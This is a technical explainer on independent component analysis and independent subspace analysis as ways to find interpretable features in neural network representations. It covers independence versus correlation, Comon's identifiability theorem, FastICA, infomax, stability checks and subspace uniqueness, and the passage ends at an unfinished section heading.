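# Independent components and independent subspaces as interpretable features: what the independence assumption gives and when it fails

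## What do independent, uncorrelated and orthogonal mean for a feature?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating data into the unseen causes that added together to produce it. It looks for directions in the data along which the values are statistically independent, so that knowing the value along one direction gives no information about the value along another. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) looks for groups of directions and requires independence only between the groups. ICA was developed in signal processing, for data such as recordings of sound or of the body's electrical activity. Researchers have since applied both methods to the internal states of neural networks, hoping that the independent parts of a state are also its meaningful parts. To judge whether they are, we need to know exactly what independence means and how it differs from zero correlation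 and orthogonality, which people often mention alongside it.

### Representations, sources and features

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers. The list it computes for one input at one place in the network is called a representation, or activation, and is a vector in a space with one dimension per entry. A feature is a direction in that space, or a subspace (a plane or a larger flat piece through the origin), that someone takes to stand for one property of the input. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image model. Subtracting the representation of a plain ball from that of a pink ball, then adding the difference to the representation of an elephant, gives a vector close to the representation of a pink elephant. The difference vector is a direction for "pink", whatever the pink object is.

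Some properties need more than one number, and the natural unit for them is a subspace. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, points out that colour can be represented as a single frequency or as a triple of red, green and blue values. Hue, as an angle on a colour wheel, takes two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and neither means much alone.

The simplest model of how such a vector arises is x = As. Here s is the list of sources (or factors), the underlying variables assumed to have generated the data, x is the observed vector, and the mixing matrix A maps s to x. Written out, x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …, where aᵢ is the i-th column of A. This column is the writing direction of source i, because the source adds aᵢ to the representation, scaled by its current value sᵢ. The inverse matrix A⁻¹ recovers the sources. Its i-th row bᵢ is the reading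 direction of source i, and the inner product bᵢ·x equals sᵢ.

A source's reading and writing directions are in general different vectors. Suppose s₁ has writing direction (1, 0) and s₂ has writing direction (1, 1), so that x = (s₁ + s₂, s₂). The dot product of x with s₁'s writing direction is s₁ + s₂. The correct reading direction for s₁ is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry of x from the first gives s₁. This direction must be perpendicular to s₂'s writing direction so that s₂ does not affect the result. Every source's reading and writing directions can lie along the same line only if the writing directions are perpendicular to one another.

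Real data may not have sources in this sense. Klindt and colleagues concede that assuming they do is somewhat controversial and compare it to believing in an ideal Platonic reality; it is much more widely accepted that features can be extracted from data. A source is part of an account of how the data were generated, while a feature is a part of a representation that somebody has picked out and interpreted.

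The inverse of A exists only when there are exactly as many sources as dimensions, but a network may need to track far more properties than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with value 1, the inner products of x with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct values. When two are active with value 1, each reads as ½ instead of 1, and when all three are, they cancel and x is zero. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on this sparsity. It is a network that learns to rebuild representations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. An encoder computes one number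 per entry, and a decoder adds up the directions, weighted by those numbers. Training penalises the rebuilding error and the amount of activity, but not dependence between entries.

### Two facts about a distribution and one about a geometry

Let y₁ and y₂ be the readings along two directions as x ranges over many inputs. They are independent when their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions, p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁)p(y₂), for every pair of values. The same definition applies to subspaces if y₁ and y₂ are vectors of coordinates, one vector per subspace. The coordinates within each vector may depend on one another.

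Ridgeway illustrates the definition with a set of coloured shapes. There are four shapes and four colours, each with probability 1/4, and each of the 16 combinations has probability 1/16, so shape and colour are independent. If we remove one combination, such as the red circle, and keep the other 15 equally likely, they are no longer independent. Red and circle each have probability 1/5, so independence would require red circles to have probability 1/25, but their probability is 0. The (shape, colour) code is the same in both cases, and only the distribution of images has changed. Independence depends on the distribution of inputs, so a claim that two features of a network are independent is incomplete without specifying that distribution.

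Zero correlation is a weaker condition on the same distribution. It requires the average of the product to equal the product of the averages, E[y₁y₂] = E[y₁]E[y₂], which rules out only a straight-line trend between the two readings. As Hinton and Sejnowski (1999) stress in *Unsupervised learning*, independence also requires all higher-order correlations to vanish, so the square of one reading must be uncorrelated with the square of the other, the cube with the square, and so on. Jointly Gaussian variables have no higher-order structure, so for them zero correlation implies independence.

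Two directions v and w are orthogonal when v·w = 0, which depends on the coordinates used for the vectors and not on the inputs. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but halving the unit of the first axis doubles every first entry, so they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with inner product 3. A network can undergo such a change and still compute the same thing. If its next layer multiplies the representation by a matrix W, we can stretch the representation by an invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, and every later number stays the same. The stretch changes the angles between writing directions but not the sources or their independence.

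The earlier mixture shows that independence and orthogonality don't imply each other. Its two sources can be independent, each with variance 1, even though their directions are 45 degrees apart. The coordinate axes of x are orthogonal, but the readings along them are s₁ + s₂ and s₂, which have a correlation of about 0.71.

In whitened data, two readings are uncorrelated exactly when their reading directions are orthogonal. If C is the covariance matrix of x, the covariance of two readings b₁·x and b₂·x is b₁ᵀCb₂. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates, for instance z = C^(−1/2)x after subtracting the mean, that makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. The covariance matrix is then the identity, so the covariance of two readings is the inner product of their reading directions. In the network's own coordinates, the two conditions need not coincide, and the best directions may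 well be oblique.

### A sum and a difference

Whitening does not produce independence, and a small example shows what it leaves behind. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives each a variance of 1. Form the scaled sum and difference

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

Both u and v have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of s₁ and s₂, which is zero, so they are uncorrelated. The directions that define them, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are also orthogonal.

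u and v are nonetheless dependent. The largest possible value of u is √6, about 2.45, which occurs only when s₁ and s₂ both equal √3, and v is then zero. In general |u| + |v| can never exceed √6, so the pairs (u, v) fill a diamond, whereas the pairs (s₁, s₂) fill a square with sides along the axes. The probability that |u| exceeds √6/2 is 1/4, and the same holds for |v|. If u and v were independent, both would exceed √6/2 in absolute value with probability 1/16, but this never happens. The covariance of u² and v² is −0.6, and it would be zero if u and v were independent.

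The pairs (s₁, s₂) and (u, v) both have the identity as their covariance, so we can't tell them apart from their correlation matrices. The same is true of every other rotation of the square. Whitening therefore leaves a family of candidate directions, and only the original axes (up to order and sign) give independent values.

The entropy of a variable is its average uncertainty, H(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), with an integral in place of the sum when y is continuous. Total correlation is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it detects dependence that the correlation matrix misses. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and otherwise it is the amount of information they share. For the full set of coloured shapes, shape and colour have 2 bits each and the pair has 4, so the total correlation is zero. Removing the red circles raises it to about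 0.07 bits. For u and v it is 1 − ln 2 in natural units, or about 0.44 bits.

The excess kurtosis of a single variable y with mean zero is E[y⁴]/E[y²]² − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, positive when the tails are heavy and negative when they are light. A variable that is zero nine times in ten and Gaussian otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 27. The value is −1.2 for the uniform sources and −0.6 for u and v, which is halfway to the Gaussian value. Mixing independent variables tends to make them look more Gaussian, and ICA uses this to recover the original axes, provided that at most one source is Gaussian.

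### Why independent parts were expected to mean something

One reason came from the study of the senses. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the relay stations between the sense organs and the brain recode incoming messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. Perfect recoding of this kind would produce a factorial code, one whose elements are independent.

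The later argument for such codes is more about learning than economy. To learn whether an event predicts a reward, an animal must know how often the event occurs overall. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, observe that if the elements of a representation are independent, the probability of any logical combination of them can be calculated from their separate probabilities. Ten on-off elements have 1,024 joint states, so an animal would generally have to learn 1,023 probabilities, but only ten if the elements are independent. The chance of "A and not B" is then the chance of A multiplied by one minus the chance of B, even if the animal has never met that combination.

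Finding such a code is harder. Barlow's method was to look for a minimum entropy code, which *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* describes as an invertible transformation that minimizes the sum of the components' individual entropies.

Such a transformation does not change the joint entropy, so the recipe amounts to minimising total correlation. Barlow offered no direct method for doing this, as the same 2015 paper notes. However, he and his colleagues did approximate a minimum entropy code for keyboard characters by repeatedly recoding pairs and triples of an original 7-bit code.

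Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew his earlier emphasis on compression, partly because the human optic nerves have about two million fibres but feed a primary visual cortex of roughly a billion neurons. He also argued that compressed codes, in which many neurons fire at once, make it hard to count how often any particular thing occurs. He kept the factorial code as an ideal because it lets the brain estimate how often elements occur together by multiplying their individual frequencies. This is a good argument that independent elements are convenient for a learner, but it doesn't show that each element corresponds to something a person would recognise.

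The other reason came from engineering, where the textbook example is a room with two people talking. In *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja (1999) place two microphones in the room, and each records a different weighted sum of the two voices. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights, which engineers call blind source separation. Jutten (2024), in *Separation of sources*, recounts that the problem began in 1982, when he, Jeanny Hérault and Bernard Ans were discussing with neuroscientists how vertebrates sense movement. Two types of nerve fibre from the muscles each carry a different mixture of a joint's position and speed. Written as an equation, this is x = As, where the weights A and the sources s are both unknown.

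They solved this by assuming that position and speed are independent. Jutten admits that this sounds strange, since speed is the rate of change of position, but holds that at any single instant one gives no information about the other. That isn't true in general. In a joint that swings like a pendulum, position and velocity are uncorrelated over a full cycle, but velocity must be zero at either end of the swing, so the two are dependent, as with the sum and the difference. The 1985 algorithm did go beyond correlation between the outputs. It adjusted the unmixing weights until nonlinear functions of the two outputs were uncorrelated, though there was no proof that the answer was unique or that the procedure would converge. In *Preface to ICA*, Sejnowski recalls that Hérault and Jutten demonstrated the separation of two mixed signals at a 1986 meeting in Snowbird, Utah.

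When separation recovers the voices in a recording, anyone can check the result by listening. Ridgeway argues more generally that a representation is hard to interpret if an equally valid one could replace it, and that true independent factors ought to be unique. But a network's representation has no known set of sources to check against, and independence alone does not make a component meaningful. A coordinate of pure noise can be independent of everything else and represent nothing, while meaningful parts can be strongly dependent. Hinton and Sejnowski give the example of noses and mouths, which are highly correlated across images and become roughly independent only given that a face is present.

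Independence is a statistical fact about a feature over some set of inputs. The question is when, if ever, it is evidence of what the feature means, whether that is what the feature stands for or what it does in the network's computation.

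## How does independent component analysis single out directions?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find directions with uncorrelated readings. It takes the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly takes the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents ICA as an extension of PCA. PCA can impose independence only up to second order, meaning zero correlation, and its directions are always orthogonal.

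Both limits matter for the earlier mixture x = (s₁ + s₂, s₂), whose writing directions lie at 0 and 45 degrees. If the sources are uncorrelated with variance 1, PCA's first direction lies at about 32 degrees, between the two writing directions, and its second at about 122 degrees. Dividing the reading along each PCA direction by its standard deviation gives 0.53s₁ + 0.85s₂ and −0.85s₁ + 0.53s₂. These are uncorrelated with variance 1, as the sources are, but they are the sources rotated by about 58 degrees.

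Correlations can't determine that angle, just as they couldn't distinguish two sources from their sum and difference. When the sources are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. A rotation matrix U satisfies UUᵀ = I, so the mixing matrix AU gives the same covariance, (AU)(AU)ᵀ = AAᵀ. An n-by-n mixing matrix has n² unknown entries, but a covariance matrix is symmetric and gives only n(n + 1)/2 equations for them. That leaves n(n − 1)/2 unknowns, which is one angle in two dimensions and 294,528 numbers in a 768-dimensional representation. This is why Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the ICA problem.

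PCA chooses its axes by variance, and they are definite whenever the variances along them differ. These axes can match the writing directions only if the writing directions are orthogonal. *An introduction to independent component analysis* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle) describes ICA as a variant of PCA in which a stronger condition, independence, removes this freedom to rotate.

### Comon's theorem

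Let x = As, where the mixing matrix A is square and invertible and the sources in s are mutually independent, with none constant and at most one Gaussian. Comon proved that if B is an invertible matrix and the entries of y = Bx are independent, then each entry is a different source multiplied by a nonzero constant. An invertible linear readout with independent outputs therefore recovers the sources, however it was found. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, point out that the outputs need only be independent in pairs, although the sources must be mutually independent.

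ICA does not determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. Since x is the sum of the terms aᵢsᵢ, we can list the terms in any order. We can also double a source and halve its writing direction, or flip the sign of both, without changing x. By convention every source has variance 1, which fixes the scale but not the sign. ICA therefore has no counterpart to PCA's ranking by variance, and the numbering of its components is arbitrary. Once a source has variance 1, the length of its writing direction shows how much it contributes to the representation.

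The conditions are restrictive for neural networks. The mixing must be linear, since independence alone does not generally identify sources after nonlinear mixing. It must also be invertible, which rules out superposition. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) extends the theory to more sources than dimensions. The rule of at most one Gaussian source no longer determines whether the mixing matrix can be recovered in this setting, so the paper gives an exact condition that does. Even if we knew all the writing directions, we could not read off every source linearly.

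*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) relaxes independence and considers sources that are only pairwise mean independent, so that knowing one source does not change the average of another. Non-Gaussianity is then no longer enough to single out directions, and the sources' higher-order statistics must meet further conditions.

### Why independent outputs cannot be mixtures

Comon's proof rests on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian or constant.

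Pavan and Miranda outline the proof using characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable y is φ(t) = E[exp(ity)]. It determines the distribution of y, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of their separate characteristic functions. Let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the logarithms of the characteristic functions of s₁ and s₂, and let

y₁ = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ and y₂ = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂.

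Because the sources are independent, the logarithm of the joint characteristic function of y₁ and y₂ is

ψ₁(a₁t + b₁r) + ψ₂(a₂t + b₂r).

If y₁ and y₂ are also independent, this expression must equal a function of t alone plus a function of r alone, so every term containing both t and r must cancel. When all four weights are nonzero and the two sums are not multiples of each other, this is possible only if ψ₁ and ψ₂ are polynomials. By a theorem associated with Marcinkiewicz, the only variables whose characteristic function is the exponential of a polynomial are Gaussians and constants.

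The scaled sum u and difference v of two sources show where the cancellation fails. For a symmetric source with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, the logarithm begins ψ(t) = −t²/2 + κt⁴/24. The quadratic parts of the two sources add up to −(t + r)²/4 − (t − r)²/4 = −(t² + r²)/2, so their mixed terms cancel and u and v are uncorrelated. The fourth-order parts add up to κ₁(t + r)⁴/96 + κ₂(t − r)⁴/96, whose mixed terms vanish only if κ₁ and κ₂ are both zero. For two uniform sources, the remaining t²r² term corresponds to the covariance of −0.6 between u² and v² found earlier.

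Comon's theorem can be proved using the matrix M = BA, which maps the sources to the outputs. Independent outputs are uncorrelated, so after we rescale the sources and outputs to variance 1, M is orthogonal. If one column of an orthogonal matrix has two or more nonzero entries, at least one other column must as well. At least two sources would then each contribute to more than one output, and by Darmois and Skitovich's result, these sources would have to be Gaussian. The theorem allows only one Gaussian source, so each output must contain only one source. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* proves the same result more simply and directly, using the second derivatives of the logarithm of the density.

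If two sources are both Gaussian, independence doesn't single out any directions. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of the data is a round cloud with no preferred axes. The sum and difference of the sources are as independent as the sources, and no amount of data can show which pair generated the representation.

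Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja explain in their textbook that ICA can still recover all the non-Gaussian sources when several others are Gaussian, but it returns arbitrary mixtures of the Gaussian ones. With ten heavy-tailed sources and twenty Gaussian ones, we would get ten meaningful directions and a 20-dimensional subspace with no preferred directions. Slightly non-Gaussian sources are identifiable in principle, but the sample may be too small to distinguish them from Gaussian ones.

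### From independence to non-Gaussianity

To turn the theorem into a procedure, we need something to optimise. Total correlation is the natural choice, but it includes the joint entropy of all the outputs, which is very hard to estimate in many dimensions. Whitening gets around this. If z is the whitened representation and y = Wz, the joint entropies satisfy

H(y) = H(z) + log |det W|.

A rotation has determinant 1, so it leaves the joint entropy unchanged. The total correlation of the outputs is then

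H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) − H(z),

where the last term is the same for every rotation. Minimising total correlation therefore means minimising the sum of the separate entropies, and each of those involves only a single variable.

Among all variables with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy. Hyvärinen and Oja measure non-Gaussianity by negentropy, which is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance minus the entropy of the variable. Since each output has variance 1, minimising the sum of entropies is the same as maximising the sum of negentropies. The most independent set of uncorrelated outputs is therefore the least Gaussian in total.

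The table shows what happens to two uniform sources as we rotate them away from their own axes. Entropies are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Rotation | Excess kurtosis of each output | Sum of the two entropies | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | 2.485 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.05 | 2.684 | 0.199 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 2.775 | 0.290 |
| 45° | −0.60 | 2.792 | 0.307 |

The joint entropy is 2.485 in every row, so the last column is just the third column minus that number.

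Excess kurtosis is easier to compute than entropy, and it follows a simple rule. Let y = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where the sources are independent with variance 1 and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so that y also has variance 1. If source i has excess kurtosis κᵢ, the excess kurtosis of y is

w₁⁴κ₁ + … + wₙ⁴κₙ.

In an equal mixture of two uniform sources, each weight is 1/√2 and its fourth power is 1/4, so the mixture's excess kurtosis is (1/4 + 1/4) × (−1.2) = −0.6. Fourth powers shrink quickly when the weight is spread over many sources. An equal mixture of 100 sources that each have an excess kurtosis of 27 has an excess kurtosis of only 0.27, so most directions in a large representation can look almost Gaussian even if every source is strongly non-Gaussian. The absolute value of the excess kurtosis reaches a local maximum wherever all the weight falls on one source, provided that source's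 excess kurtosis isn't zero.

Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers, though. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of 1,000 values with variance 1, one of which equals 10. That value contributes 10⁴/1,000 = 10 to the average fourth power, so the excess kurtosis is at least 7 whatever the other 999 values are. The classical approximation of negentropy for a symmetric variable, the square of the kurtosis divided by 48, has the same weakness. It can also be inaccurate: for a uniform source it gives 0.03, when the true value is about 0.18. Hyvärinen and Oja prefer to average a function that grows more slowly than the fourth power, such as log cosh y, and compare the result with the average for a Gaussian.

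### FastICA

FastICA is an algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja introduced in 1997. Hyvärinen describes it in his list *Publications by topic* as probably the most widely used algorithm for ICA, and researchers have since applied it to language models. It works as follows:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean representation.
2. Whiten the centred data with a matrix V, which gives z = Vx. It is common to discard directions of very small variance at this point.
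3. Choose a random vector w of length 1 and compute the reading wᵀz for every input.
4. Replace w with E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)]w, where the averages run over the inputs, and rescale the result to length 1. The function g is the derivative of the chosen measure of non-Gaussianity, so log cosh gives g = tanh.
5. Repeat step 4 until the old and new vectors lie along the same line. They may point in opposite directions, since the sign is free.
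6. Start again from another random vector to find the next component. After each update, subtract from w its projections onto the vectors already found, then rescale it. This keeps the new output uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

The update in step 4 is easiest to understand with the kurtosis version, g(y) = y³. Suppose the current reading is q₁s₁ + q₂s₂. For independent sources, taking the averages in the update turns each weight qᵢ into κᵢqᵢ³, before the rescaling. If the sources have equal kurtosis, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger is cubed. In the mixture at the start of this section, PCA left weights of 0.53 and 0.85, a ratio of 0.618. The ratio becomes 0.236 after one update, 0.013 after two and about 0.000002 after three, when the reading is almost purely s₂. This is called cubic convergence, and the algorithm needs no step size. In the example with uniform sources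 in Hyvärinen and Oja's textbook, it converged in two updates.

The source that a run finds first depends on its starting point. Subtracting projections one component at a time also passes any error in the early components on to the later ones. The alternative is to update all the vectors together and then orthogonalize them jointly, so that no component takes precedence. This is done by replacing W, the matrix whose rows are the vectors, with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W.

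The rows of WV are the reading directions in the original coordinates, and the columns of its inverse are the writing directions. FastICA keeps its vectors orthogonal only in the whitened space, so it can recover non-orthogonal writing directions such as those of our mixture. However, it always makes the outputs uncorrelated over the sample, so it cannot recover correlated sources exactly.

### Infomax and maximum likelihood

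In infomax, which Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1995, each output yᵢ of a neural network passes through an increasing function φᵢ that squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training maximises the joint entropy of the squashed outputs, which is highest when they are independent and uniformly distributed. If φᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of source i, squashing the source produces a uniform variable, so the correct unmixing reaches the maximum.

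Maximum likelihood starts from an assumed density fᵢ for each source and looks for the unmixing matrix B that makes the observed data most probable. The average log-likelihood per input is

E[log f₁(b₁·x)] + … + E[log fₙ(bₙ·x)] + log |det B|,

where bᵢ is the i-th row of B. As Hyvärinen and Oja explain, this is the same objective as Infomax when the slope of each φᵢ is fᵢ. If the assumed densities match the actual densities of the outputs, it also equals minus the total correlation, up to a constant.

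The assumed densities generally need only be right about whether each source has heavier or lighter tails than a Gaussian, but getting this wrong can give completely wrong results. FastICA can find both kinds of source with the same function g, and Hyvärinen and Oja show that it can be interpreted as a fixed-point method for maximising the likelihood. The three approaches differ in how they search and in what they assume about the sources' distributions, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the ICA model is true.

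### Components without sources

None of these algorithms tests whether independent sources exist. FastICA returns as many components as we ask for, up to the dimension of the data. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if the ICA model does not hold, we get projection pursuit directions, along which the data look interestingly non-Gaussian. These directions may be worth studying, but Comon's theorem does not justify treating them as sources.

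If a hue is coded by the cosine and sine of an angle and all hues are equally common, the whitened pairs lie evenly around a circle of radius √2. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, but they are dependent, because their squares always add up to 2. All of this remains true however the axes are rotated. The kurtosis version of the FastICA update turns every unit vector w into −1.5w, so the algorithm stops at whatever direction it starts from and returns two components with arbitrary axes.

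Small samples cause a different failure. With 1,000 inputs and almost as many dimensions, there is generally a direction along which one chosen input has a value of about 32 and all the others are about zero, even if the data are pure Gaussian noise. The excess kurtosis along this direction is close to 1,000, but the direction reflects only that input. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend reducing the dimension before ICA partly to prevent this overlearning.

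Sometimes we can check the components against known causes. Hyvärinen and Oja report a recording of brain activity with 122 magnetic channels. The experimenters asked the subject to blink, move his eyes and clench his teeth, and placed a digital watch a metre from the helmet. FastICA produced separate components for the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and the watch, while the clenching split into two components that seemed to match two sets of muscles. They also analysed 140 weeks of cash flow from 40 shops in a retail chain. Some components followed Christmas and the summer holidays. They suggested that another reflected the chain's competitive position, but acknowledged that other interpretations were possible. Components of a neural network are usually more like this last one, with no known cause to check against, so researchers also need statistical checks.

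### Checking the components

One check is to run the algorithm many times. The ICASSO procedure does this with new random starting vectors, random resamples of the inputs, or both. It pools the components from all the runs, measures the similarity of each pair by the absolute value of their correlation, and groups similar components by hierarchical clustering. Each cluster's stability score is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity between its members and all other components. A component that reappears in every run forms a tight cluster with a score near 1.

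Repeating the search from new starting vectors shows whether it gets stuck in different places, while resampling the inputs shows whether the result depends on accidents of the sample. In the hue example, a particular sample will not be perfectly even around the circle, so some axes will score slightly better than others, and repeated runs on that sample may well agree on them. Resampling the inputs would change those axes.

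Comparing components across datasets is a stricter test. If two datasets share the same mixing matrix and the theorem's conditions hold in both, ICA should find the same writing directions in both, even if the distributions of the sources differ. A mismatch means that one of those assumptions fails or that the samples are too small. The directions have to be compared in the original coordinates, because each dataset has its own whitening matrix. The comparison also needs a baseline for chance. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03 in absolute value, but the best match for a given direction among 768 random candidates has an absolute cosine of about 0.12.

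Stable components can still be dependent. Suppose a shared switch sets two independent heavy-tailed values, each with an excess kurtosis of 3, to zero on nine inputs in ten. The excess kurtosis is then 57 along each original axis and 42 along the diagonals between them, so with enough data FastICA will find the original axes every time. The two outputs are uncorrelated, but whenever one is nonzero so is the other, and their total correlation is about 0.47 bits.

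We therefore have to measure the dependence that remains after ICA. We can correlate the squares or absolute values of each pair of outputs, which would expose the shared switch. Estimating the mutual information of each pair (the total correlation of two variables) also detects other forms of dependence. With finite samples, these estimates are above zero even for independent variables, so we need to compare them with estimates made after shuffling one output across inputs.

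Pairwise measures can miss dependence among three or more outputs. For example, if two outputs are independent random signs, +1 or −1, and a third is their product, then every pair is independent, but any two determine the third. Pavan and Miranda's result that pairwise independence is enough applies only when the outputs are linear mixtures of mutually independent sources, which is the assumption we are trying to test.

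Total correlation would detect every such case, but it again requires the joint entropy. The difference in total correlation between two rotations of the same whitened data is much easier to estimate, because the joint entropy cancels and only the separate entropies remain. This difference measures how much dependence ICA has removed compared with PCA or a random rotation, but not how much is left.

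## What changes when the independent units are subspaces?

Dependence that remains after ICA may mean that the algorithm failed or that the data contain units with more than one dimension. The hue circle is the simplest case. No pair of independent one-dimensional sources can account for its cosine and sine, but the plane that contains them may well be independent of everything else in the representation. Other cyclic properties, such as the day of the week, raise the same problem. If we code the day as a single number, it has to jump when the week restarts, which puts Sunday far from Monday. A circle can keep them adjacent, but it needs two dimensions.

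### From lines to subspaces

ICA leaves the sign and scale of each source open, but the product of a source and its mixing vector, a₁s₁, is the same whichever we choose. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, therefore described the data as a sum of vectors, each confined to its own line through the origin, which gives the model a unique solution. Some of these lines can then be replaced with planes or larger subspaces. When Cardoso applied this to an electrocardiogram from a pregnant woman, the mother's heartbeat took up a two-dimensional component and the foetus's a one-dimensional one.

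ISA keeps the equation x = As, with A square and invertible, but divides the entries of s into mutually independent groups. Entries within a group may depend on one another in any way. Each group contributes to x through several columns of A, which span its subspace. To find the groups, we minimise the total correlation between them. On whitened data this again means minimising a sum of entropies, but each is now the entropy of a vector, which is much harder to estimate than that of a single number.

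### Groups that ignore phase

One way around the estimation problem is to assume a shape for the distribution within each group. Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, assume that it is spherically symmetric, so that the density depends only on the distance from the origin. The data then enter the likelihood only through the energy of each group, which is the sum of its squared readings:

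eⱼ = Σ (bᵢ·x)², summed over the reading directions bᵢ in group j.

The average log-likelihood per input is

E[log p(e₁)] + … + E[log p(e_J)] + log |det B|,

where J is the number of groups, B is the matrix of reading directions and p(e) is the density at any point of a group's subspace with energy e. If every group has one dimension, this becomes the ICA likelihood for sources with symmetric densities. On whitened data the rows of B can be orthonormal, and the last term is then zero.

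For images they suggest log p(e) = −α√e + β, where e is the energy of a group and α and β are constants. Rotations don't change the length of a whitened input, so the group energies for that input add up to the same total under any rotation. With four groups and a total of 4, the square roots add up to 2 if one group has all the energy, and to 4 if the groups share it equally. The likelihood is therefore highest when the subspaces are chosen so that only a few groups are active on any one input.

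Hyvärinen and Hoyer fitted the model to 16 × 16 pixel patches from black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They removed each patch's mean brightness, reduced the data to 160 dimensions with PCA, and fitted 40 groups of four directions. Every writing direction, viewed as an image, was a small set of light and dark stripes that faded out at the edges. The four patterns in a group had roughly the same orientation and stripe width and lay close together, but their phases, meaning where the light and dark stripes fall within each pattern, differed greatly.

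The energy of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart does not depend on phase. A striped input with contrast r and phase φ gives readings of about r cos φ and r sin φ. As the stripes move, each reading swings between r and −r, but the sum of their squares stays at about r². Similarly, in the primary visual cortex, simple cells respond to stripes only at the right phase, whereas complex cells respond at any phase and tolerate small shifts in position. Hyvärinen and Hoyer identify the square root of a group's energy with the response of a complex cell. They found that four-dimensional subspaces tolerated shifts much better than two-dimensional ones.

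Earlier models had learned such invariance from sequences in which an image changed smoothly over time. This model used patches from random locations, so still images must contain enough information to group the filters. Some of the invariance was built in, because rotating a vector within its subspace never changes its length. The model learned from the images that filters in the same group naturally share an orientation but differ in phase. *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) describes the method as maximising the independence between the lengths of the projections, which is a weaker condition than full independence between the groups.

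### Uniqueness and the size of the groups

The modellers chose four dimensions per group. Such a choice is a problem for ISA in general because more than one grouping can satisfy its definition. For example, three independent sources can form the groups {1, 2} and {3}, or {1} and {2, 3}. The trivial grouping, with everything in one group, also satisfies the definition.

Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, removes this freedom by requiring every group to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible linear map can split off a lower-dimensional part that is independent of the rest. If the data have a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent part, such a decomposition exists and is unique up to the order of the groups and the choice of basis within each one. Any Gaussian parts form a single subspace with no preferred directions, as in ICA. *Independent subspace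 analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) described a general proof as an open question and sketched one. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) then proved the result for any random vector with finite covariance.

For a representation made up of a hue circle and an independent brightness, the theorem fixes one plane and one line. The axes within the plane remain arbitrary. We can rotate them, or even stretch the circle into an ellipse, and still describe the same group equally well. The whole plane is therefore the unit to interpret, since the meaning of its first coordinate depends on the choice of axes. An interpretation should apply to something that does not depend on the basis, such as the position of a point relative to other points in the plane.

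The data determine the sizes of the groups, so we can't choose them freely. If the data consist of an irreducible group of three dimensions and a single source, no division into two independent pairs exists, but an algorithm set to find pairs will still return two. Theis points out that a division into groups that are only as independent as possible may not be unique and can depend on the algorithm. This also applies to the 40 groups of image filters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are the irreducible parts of natural images.

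The definition lets the data determine the group sizes and applies to any data, but if no part of the space is exactly independent of the rest, the only irreducible group is the whole space. Weak dependence throughout a representation could be enough to cause this. In practice an algorithm has to ignore dependence below some threshold, so the group sizes depend on that threshold.

Theis's algorithm computes a set of matrices from the fourth-order statistics of the whitened data. In the right coordinates, the entries that link independent groups are zero, so every matrix consists of blocks along the diagonal, one per group. The algorithm finds a rotation that makes all the matrices as nearly diagonal as possible, sets entries below a threshold to zero, and reorders the coordinates to bring the remaining entries into blocks. In a test with 10,000 samples, the true group sizes were 1, 2, 2,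 2 and 3, but the algorithm returned 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 because it split one of the two-dimensional groups. Theis reports that the algorithm was quite sensitive to the threshold.

### When ICA followed by grouping is enough

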